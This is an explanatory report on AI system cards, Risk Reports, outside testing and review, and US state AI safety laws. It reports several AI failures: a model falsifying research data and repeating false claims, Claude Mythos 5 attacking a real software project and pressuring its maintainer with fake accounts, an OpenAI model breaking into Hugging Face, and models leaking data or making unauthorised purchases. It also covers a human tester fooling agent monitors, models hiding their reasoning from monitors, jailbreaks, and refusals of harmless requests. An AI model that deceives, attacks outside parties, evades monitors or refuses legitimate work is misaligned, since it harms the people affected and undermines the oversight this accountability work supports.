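| Dangers assessed under the framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misalignment | The same as for Opus 5.5 |
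| Cyberattack | Under the framework | In a separate section | In a separate section |
| Figures that would suggest a crossing | A score for each biology test | A doubling of the pace of AI development | None clear enough for novel weapons, in Mowshowitz's view |
| Outside testers named | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan | METR, Frontier Design | METR, UK AI Security Institute |

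The contents also change as companies learn what can go wrong. Mowshowitz's guide to the 5.2 card lists sections on impossible tasks, on publishing harmful content to public software registries, and on whether the model tries to protect its goals from training. None of these has its own heading in the 5.1 card. The additions make the newer card more useful but make the two models' overall records harder to compare.

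Google DeepMind publishes its full evaluation results and its plans for safeguards in safety reports, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, and summarises them in its model cards. This keeps the cards short, but someone who reads only the card could mistake the summary for all the evidence.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025, several companies published cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish its card until August. That card was only a few pages long and covered misuse, worrying tendencies such as dishonesty, and knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking.

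All three companies have since published more promptly. xAI published its card for Grok 4.1 when it released the model in November 2025. Google published both a model card and a safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, which it released the same month, and OpenAI published its card for Astra on release day. A late card leaves customers and researchers without an account of the risks just when many people start using the model.

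### What the companies promise to publish

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about "major deployments", including the scope of its tests, the results in each Tracked Category and the reasons for its decision. For a model beyond a High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards. It may summarise or withhold details to protect safety or its intellectual property. OpenAI doesn't define "major deployment", so it has some freedom to decide that a release needs no report.

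Anthropic does not promise in the RSP to publish a system card for every model. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis in two situations:

- when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose main risks it has already analysed in public;
- within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed in public.

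Anthropic can publish this analysis in a system card or in some other form. The RSP therefore allows it to release a model without a card if the model is no more capable than its predecessors, though the law might require some disclosure. In practice, Anthropic publishes detailed cards even for models that don't advance the frontier. It concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier, but still published a full card for it.

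Google DeepMind describes its safety reports and model cards as its current practice, and it sets no deadline for them on its safety page.

### Risk Reports

A system card is organised mainly around tests of one model, and a Risk Report around an argument about all the models it covers. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) consists largely of eight claims and the evidence for each. One claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and another is that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned without Anthropic having noticed. Anthropic then lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This structure lets a critic challenge a particular claim and see which conclusions depend on it.

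The report also covers an apparently unreleased model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". Among internal models, a Risk Report must cover at least those that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

In each report, Anthropic must also describe any noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report, any failures to meet its published safety goals, and its decisions to use certain models internally since then. A card published on release day can't include this information about its own model, because the model has little history yet.

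In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The card referred readers to the August Risk Report, where Anthropic had explained that recent incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain. Three weeks later, in the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" and cited the same report. Readers of the Opus card therefore need the Risk Report for much of the reasoning behind the rating.

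A new Anthropic model can go about seven months without appearing in a Risk Report. Each report covers the situation on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can come up to six months after that. A model released the day after the chosen date could therefore be left out until the second report. Anthropic published cards for at least three new models between the start of September and mid-November, so cards remain the main source on its newest models.

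Anthropic can withhold parts of a Risk Report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full version, which makes it harder to hide an embarrassing finding behind a redaction.

### Why scores are hard to compare

Two models' scores on a test with the same name may reflect different scoring rules. For example, OpenAI reports scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, both before and after adjusting for length. It adjusts them because long answers can earn extra credit by including more information. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

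| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score before adjustment | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| Average length in characters | 2,313 | 1,760 |
| Adjustment | −1.9 | +1.4 |
| Score after adjustment | 56.5 | 58.3 |

Astra is behind GPT-5.5 before the adjustment and ahead after it. The adjustment is reasonable, but a reader would learn very little from comparing Astra's adjusted score with another company's unadjusted one.

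The same problem affects tests of dangerous capabilities. For the Astra card, OpenAI changed how it scores ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws, and the change slightly raised scores. It also replaced the faulty grader on another cyber test. In its replay of real coding tasks, it now looks for 11 types of misbehaviour instead of 6, so a rise in flags since an earlier card could come from worse behaviour or just from the wider search.

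Companies also test different versions of a model. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally released. One card gives three scores for Astra on SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI got 55.8 or 63.1 percent, depending on how it treated refusals. SecureBio tested a pre-release version, left out the refused questions and got 57.8 percent.

Safeguards can change a Claude model's score even when the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 from tests with safeguards on, unless otherwise noted. That is the right choice for customers, who will use the model that way, but it can hide capabilities that matter when judging whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

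Test conditions can matter just as much. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces and measured how often they caused unintended harm, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised purchase. Without instructions on when to ask for approval, Sol caused such harm in 18.8 percent of cases and Astra in 3.4 percent, a ratio of 5.5. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0 and 3.0 percent, a ratio of 2.7. The comparison with instructions describes ordinary use better, but the one without them shows more about the models themselves.

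Readers should also check what a percentage measures. In OpenAI's test of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The two tests used different attacks, so neither figure can be calculated from the other, but the second better reflects the situation of someone facing a persistent attacker.

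The most reliable comparison is between models in the same table, after checking the notes on versions and settings. Comparisons between different companies' models are less reliable, partly because companies often copy their rivals' figures. Anthropic says it generally takes these figures from other developers' publications or public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself.

### Corrections

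A card can change after publication, so anyone who quotes one should record the date. OpenAI made six entries in the Astra card's change log in its first month:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Explained which alignment tests it built after training, and added warnings about what they can establish |
| 9 September | Renamed and rewrote the discussion of models that reason about how they will be graded, and removed a chart |
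| 22 September | Corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, which came from a wrongly configured test |
| 22 September | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 22 September | Noted that it had updated some alignment tests, with Astra's new results in the appendix |
| 29 September | Added an appendix on "dots", agents powered by Astra |

None of these entries changes a finding under the Preparedness Framework. The first still matters, because a model can do well on a test just from having been trained on similar problems. OpenAI now states that it finished training Astra before it built two of its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, which makes the good results more convincing. It also warns that a test with no failures does not show that Astra will obey every restriction elsewhere.

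Readers who saw only the launch announcement may have missed these warnings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page published on release day, has almost the same text as the overview in the card. But its alignment paragraph lacks a sentence, now in the card, about the limits of the tests and the problem of evaluation awareness.

The HealthBench entry gives neither the old scores nor the size of the error. Anthropic's logs often give more detail. One records a change in a Claude Opus 4.6 score from 70.7 to 70.6 percent. In the same log, Anthropic says it changed its description of an earlier commitment from "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" to "all future frontier models" to match the original promise. The word "frontier" narrows the commitment, and readers would probably not have noticed it without the log.

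Small corrections to test settings can also matter. The Opus 4.8 card originally listed a limit of one million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for one test, and Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited budget. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level listed for Fable 5's best result on another test. Someone trying to repeat either test from the original card would have used the wrong settings.

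Anthropic posts old versions of its RSP along with marked-up comparisons. Companies could do the same for system cards, so readers wouldn't have to save their own copies.

### A checklist for "not crossed"

A company's summary can make the evidence for a finding sound more direct than it is. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says the model is far from replacing its researchers and that outside testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, which is close to what the threshold covers, but METR says it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic's sentence is accurate, but a hurried reader could mistake it for independent confirmation of its finding.

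The checklist below is for any claim that a model has not crossed a threshold. The right-hand column applies it to OpenAI's claim that Astra is not Critical in biology.

| Question | Astra and the Critical threshold in biology |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the company claiming? | That Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical", which is weaker than saying it lacks the ability |
| Does a test cover each part of the threshold? | No. All four tests are about biological design |
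| Who chose the warning scores, and when? | OpenAI, with expert advice. The biology section doesn't say whether it did so before seeing Astra's results |
| How far below them is the model, and is it catching up? | Far below on two tests and closer on a third. On SHP2, the protein test, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40 in one release, against a threshold of 0.60 |
| Did the testers bring out the model's best? | They gave it tools, and reported a helpful-only version on three of the four tests |
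| What did outsiders examine, and does any of it point the other way? | SecureBio tested other biological skills and found some gains |
| What protects people if the claim is wrong? | The safeguards for High remain in place |

The most worrying answer is that none of the four tests covers the route to Critical in which a model works without human help. Even the lowest scores on these tests therefore cannot rule out Critical by themselves.

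SecureBio's results partly fill the gap. Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate workable protein designs within the time and computing limits. The helpful-only version also gave the first answer to receive full marks on both criteria in a test of evading biological screening. But its average score on that test was almost the same as Sol's (0.728 compared with 0.726), and SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the full-marks answer would work in practice.

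OpenAI's claim is probably right about design, since Astra fell far short on the coronavirus and phage tests. The card gives much less reason for confidence about work without human help. The claim may also not hold for long, since two more gains like the last one would bring the SHP2 score to its threshold.

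## Testing and review by outsiders

Outsiders check a developer's safety work in three ways. Testers run experiments on the model, reviewers examine the developer's evidence and reasoning, and graders score its published documents.

Suppose Halden's virology test has a faulty answer key, which makes H4 look less capable than it is. A tester with different questions might discover H4's real ability, but would not learn how Halden reached its conclusion. A reviewer who could read Halden's transcripts might notice the faulty key, but would probably miss a danger that Halden never tested for. A grader would see only a published score below a published warning level, and might even give Halden credit for setting that level. Graders are more useful for comparing companies, because they can read every company's published documents without anyone's permission.

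### Who tested Astra

Irregular's cyber tests were part of the evidence OpenAI considered when it found that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI also gave other outside groups access:

| Tester | What it could use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | A pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards | OpenAI doesn't say how long it had |
| UK AI Security Institute | Astra and its raw written reasoning | Too little time for some of the planned depth |
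| Apollo Research | A near-final version, for three days | Could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for comparison |
| Gray Swan | A version with safeguards on | Tested only prompt injection |
| Four private red teams, which OpenAI doesn't name | An interface that showed which layer of safeguards had blocked a request | Looked only for jailbreaks |

SecureBio's results support OpenAI's view that refusals explain most of the largest jumps in Astra's reported biology scores. With refused questions left out, SecureBio found no general rise in knowledge. Astra's 57.8 percent on the virology test was the highest score SecureBio had seen, but Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9 percent versus 66.5) and lower on another biology test (61.6 percent versus 67.6). The gains were clearer in practical work. The helpful-only version of Astra reached 83 percent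 of the published performance when SecureBio asked it to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, compared with 69 percent for Sol, though on only six tasks.

SecureBio also tested Astra's safeguards and found that, with them on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol. OpenAI's own biology tests produced higher figures, with the model alone responding safely to 99.8 percent of severe requests and 97.0 percent of dual-use ones, which have both harmful and legitimate purposes.

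OpenAI's figures may still be right. The two organisations used different requests, and OpenAI may want Astra to answer some that SecureBio would block. SecureBio had also noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers a model gives instead of refusing can vary a lot in how risky they are. But a safety score clearly depends on who decides what the model should refuse, which is a good reason to have outsiders write some of the tests. The improvement also came with more refusals of harmless requests. Astra turned away 4.7 percent of SecureBio's harmless requests, compared with 1 percent for Sol.

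The private red teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock a meaningful range of forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software. OpenAI's red-teamers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of their automated work used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The outside teams may have tested Astra after OpenAI added protections against the jailbreaks it found. Either way, readers can't judge a finding of "no jailbreaks" without knowing how much effort the testers made and what access they had.

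### What the UK institute and Apollo found

The UK AI Security Institute examined whether people could still monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Without writing any reasoning down, Astra had a 50 percent success rate on maths problems that would take a skilled person about 31 minutes. Sol had the same success rate on problems that would take 3.6 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing.

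The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it could not finish testing Astra on longer tasks with tools. It said that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis, and that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training.

The institute also found a practical problem that OpenAI's staff could easily have missed. Outside users normally see summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and in long cyber exercises up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing. Anyone who planned to monitor Astra by reading the summaries, as the institute did, would have seen little of its reasoning.

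Apollo set Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified the data. Astra did so in 0.17 percent of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36 percent for Sol (36 of 100). Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person under follow-up questioning. Apollo did not treat Astra's lower rate as strong evidence of better alignment, because Astra often remarked that it might be in a test.

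### Testing Claude and Gemini

The UK institute based its test of whether Astra would attack outside targets on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. One of these attacks happened during the institute's own work. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in July Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The institute said no harm resulted.

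When the institute replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked no less often if it was told that its target was a real, unrelated person. This makes it harder to dismiss Astra's simulated attacks on the grounds that Astra may have known they were harmless. But Astra is a different model, and the replay was also a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, though they also said more often that they were being tested.

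METR has had unusually close access for an outside tester of Anthropic's models. Its June progress report describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents (METR, 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do what the researcher did.

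That conclusion depends on models needing to write their plans down where a monitor can read them. The UK institute's results suggest that this need is declining, at least for Astra.

Google also took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies themselves, a risk that tests of a finished product can miss, but it was not a test of a specific Gemini release. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that the UK institute had received early access and that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode had made independent assessments.

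### Anthropic's rules on external review

Outside testers can show that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed, but they usually can't judge the developer's whole argument for releasing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most detailed rules on letting outsiders review that argument.

| Question | Rule for reviews of Risk Reports |
|---|---|
| When must a review happen? | When the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version is "significantly redacted", or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one |
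| What counts as significantly redacted? | Readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions |
| Who can do it? | Experts in testing for dangerous capabilities who have reasons to be candid. The organisation, the reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and these people can't have close personal relationships with anyone there |
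| Who chooses them? | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
| What do they see? | The full report, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Different reviewers can take different sections |
| How long do they have? | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days |
| What can they publish? | Anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them |

The rules on independence and publication are good. The trigger for a review is much weaker, because both of its conditions must hold and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. It has never found that one has, so the policy has never automatically required a review. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund warn that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic says it is starting small because no well-established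 organisations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

The condition about redactions makes some sense because anyone can criticise a complete report, but an unredacted report can still rest on evidence the public never sees. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any redactions, yet METR found that much of the argument relied on internal tests and an unpublished staff survey.

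Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, though the review can be private. It did not request one for the August report. TNW, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, listed external review first among what would settle the questions the report raised. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least request a review next time.

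Anthropic also promises to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Such a check could show that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but not that the report was correct.

### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not require. In 2025 it asked METR to review its report on whether Claude Opus 4 might carry out sabotage. Anthropic (2025) called this review "a pilot of a potential future accountability process". METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

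METR was more critical in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR had several objections:

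- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have chosen it, but 40 percent is not a low risk.
- Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which could have pushed the results downward.
- The survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
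- METR's earlier research had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work.
- Even if AI can't fully automate research, it might still speed it up dramatically, for example by running every experiment while people choose the overall direction.

METR also found an error in Anthropic's report, which said that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, which nobody could have learned by testing the model or reading the published report. METR (2026) called the error a significant issue in its original review, but removed the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

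METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The public had also used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. This is good evidence about the model, but much of it came after the release, so it can't show that Anthropic's conclusion was justified in February.

METR's review was also slow, taking about nine weeks from its start on 6 March to publication on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. The current policy's 30-day target would help, but even a month is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks.

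### What OpenAI and Google promise

OpenAI leaves most outside checks to its own judgement. Under the Preparedness Framework, it will work with third parties to test a model's capabilities or attack its safeguards if it thinks a release warrants this and suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask independent experts for their opinion. Google's framework also lets the company decide whether to use outside evaluators. Neither company promises to publish an outside review of its full argument for releasing a model.

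OpenAI arranges more outside testing than it promises, with at least nine outside organisations working on Astra, but its reasoning gets less outside scrutiny. The safeguards section of the Astra card summarises a longer internal report, which the Safety Advisory Group used for its recommendation. OpenAI showed three detailed biological attack scenarios to a few trusted outsiders but doesn't report their comments.

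### Grading the documents

Graders don't need access to a model or to private evidence. The Future of Life Institute's index relies on the judgement of a panel of experts. Stelling and colleagues used a method from the nonprofit SaferAI, with fixed criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Their scores for the twelve frameworks ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored only 52 percent. One of the most common failings was the lack of a numerical limit on the risk a company would accept, and OpenAI and Google still have not set one.

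Scores like these depend on how the graders weight each criterion. Suppose one company gets 80 percent for identifying risks and 20 percent for governance, and another gets 30 and 60. With equal weights, the first company ranks higher, with 50 percent to the second's 45. If governance counts twice as much, the second ranks higher, with 50 percent to the first's 40. The scores on individual criteria are therefore more informative than the overall ranking.

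A bigger problem is that graders of frameworks reward promises. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it kept its existing safeguards, so a grader could have lowered its score even though its conduct had not changed. Williams and Freund disliked losing the commitment, but thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. Graders can consider conduct as well as promises, but they still rely partly on what companies tell them, as the Future of Life Institute did when it first rated xAI's framework and gave it a generous score.

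### Depending on the developer for access

The developer decides whether to let testers and reviewers in, which version they test, how long they have and how much of the model's reasoning they can read. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but OpenAI's card for Astra does not list METR among the testers or explain the omission. An organisation that wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if nobody pressures it to. Anthropic's independence rules only partly address this. They give a team that depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies as an example of an unsuitable reviewer.

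Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its May review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing from the text. METR's criticism is good evidence that the arrangement did not silence it. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that it was conducting a review, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR still wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details. A legal right of access would further reduce reviewers' dependence on the companies.

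### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

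The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

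The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to control some information, such as details that would help attackers, and an employee whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator could still share too much. But if Korbak's account is accurate, at least one employee who did that job found it unclear what would break the rules. Other employees might then tell evaluators as little as possible, and the evaluators might never know what they had missed.

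Anthropic's policy would only partly prevent such a dispute. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and to protect people from retaliation for reporting violations of the policy. OpenAI's accusation was about confidential information, which these promises don't clearly cover. A written agreement between the company and the evaluator, listing what staff can share and whom to ask when they are unsure, would protect both sides better.

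## What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, turned much of what developers had been doing voluntarily into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The act also protects employees in a situation close to the dispute at OpenAI. Since January 2026, a developer may not punish staff who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. This protection does not cover outside evaluators such as METR.

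### Who California's law covers

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts toward this total. If Halden used 8 × 10^25 operations to train H4 and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the law covers H4. Most of the important duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliated companies.

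| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
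| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | No | Yes |

Only large developers face the act's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalties. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A California Legislature analysis of the bill's last amendments shows that the maximum was previously $10 million.

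OpenAI's legal framework takes its figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from this law. The law covers such harm only if the model causes it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. It does not include speeding up AI research, so GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for self-improvement does not by itself trigger any requirement under the act.

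### What a company must publish

A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the decision to release, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights, incidents, and the risks from internal use. The list resembles the elements METR looked for in voluntary frameworks because the legislature was building on existing industry practice, as it says in the act.

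The law adds a duty to "write, implement, [and] comply with" whatever the company publishes, but it doesn't set any thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A company could probably satisfy the point about outside assessment by explaining that it uses outsiders when it sees fit.

By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outsiders' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. Publishing the card three weeks late, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would now break the law for any model above the computing threshold.

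A developer does not have to publish a report on a model that it keeps inside the company. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. An earlier draft would have made such assessments public. The change matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, as events in the summer of 2026 showed.

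### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

Both companies wrote a second document to comply with the law. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) as its framework under SB 53, so the Preparedness Framework can use different definitions and cover models regardless of how much computing power was used to train them.

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", but it leaves the statutory definition of catastrophic risk to its compliance framework so that the policy doesn't have to cover every legal obligation.

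These are good reasons, but the split also limits how many promises the state can enforce:

| What a company might want to do | In a voluntary framework | In its Californian framework |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken a threshold or safeguard | Allowed, subject to its own rules | Allowed, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Drop one of the ten subjects | Allowed | Not allowed |
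| Go two years without a review | Allowed, subject to its own rules | Not allowed |
| Break a promise that is still in force | No penalty for the breach itself | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Withdraw the document | Allowed | Not allowed while the law covers the company |

So developers can still change their compliance frameworks. Anthropic, for example, could make a change to its Californian framework like its last-minute narrowing of the theft standard in 2025, but it would have to explain the change publicly.

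The choice of document matters because the Preparedness Framework tells OpenAI to halt development at Critical, while the FGF is milder. In the FGF, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. Whether OpenAI broke the instruction to halt when it kept training in August is therefore mainly a question of whether it kept its word, rather than whether it broke the law. The attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a framework under the act, because the act defines one by its contents and OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices. That argument seems hard to win because OpenAI has named the FGF as the one that applies.

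The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a system card or a voluntary framework. A company can revise a voluntary promise whenever it likes, but it can't claim to be keeping one that it knows it has abandoned. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

A company that used one document for both purposes would make all its safety promises enforceable, which would give it a reason to make fewer of them.

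### The Hugging Face break-in

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model doesn't fit easily into any of them.

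| Reportable event | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, resulting in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | Far below 50 casualties or, as far as anyone has reported, $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but again with no reported injury |
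| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Depends on whether the model deceived OpenAI or merely escaped its notice |

The fourth kind excludes tests designed to provoke deception. That exclusion probably wouldn't apply here, because OpenAI was testing the model's ability to attack software.

The state concluded that the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto the broader SB 1047 and then sign the narrower SB 53. Since the break-in, OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

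The definition is a weakness because incident reports are most useful when they describe near misses, which let officials act before someone dies. A model that breaks into another company's systems during a test is a very clear near miss.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, which also notes reports of a widening federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Bonta sued on 16 November. He claims that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes the accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards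 and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users.

SB 53 has no general requirement that safeguards be adequate. To use the act against OpenAI over its safeguards, the state would have to show that the company broke its own framework or misled people about it. The state could start with OpenAI's statement, listed among its security measures in the FGF, that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in a closed environment with limited outgoing connections. A model got from a test into Hugging Face's systems, so it is reasonable to ask whether OpenAI did this. OpenAI could reply that "by default" allows exceptions, and that it lists the measure as a protection against insiders.

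The state can also bring a case under other laws. SB 53 leaves every duty under those laws in place, so a company can't defend itself against a claim of unfair or careless conduct just by showing that it published the documents SB 53 requires.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the negotiations replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law. For example, the original bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but the final law uses California's definition instead.

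Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes the act as the first state law to require outside audits. The penalties and starting dates for Illinois in the table come from another firm, Latham & Watkins.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
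| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

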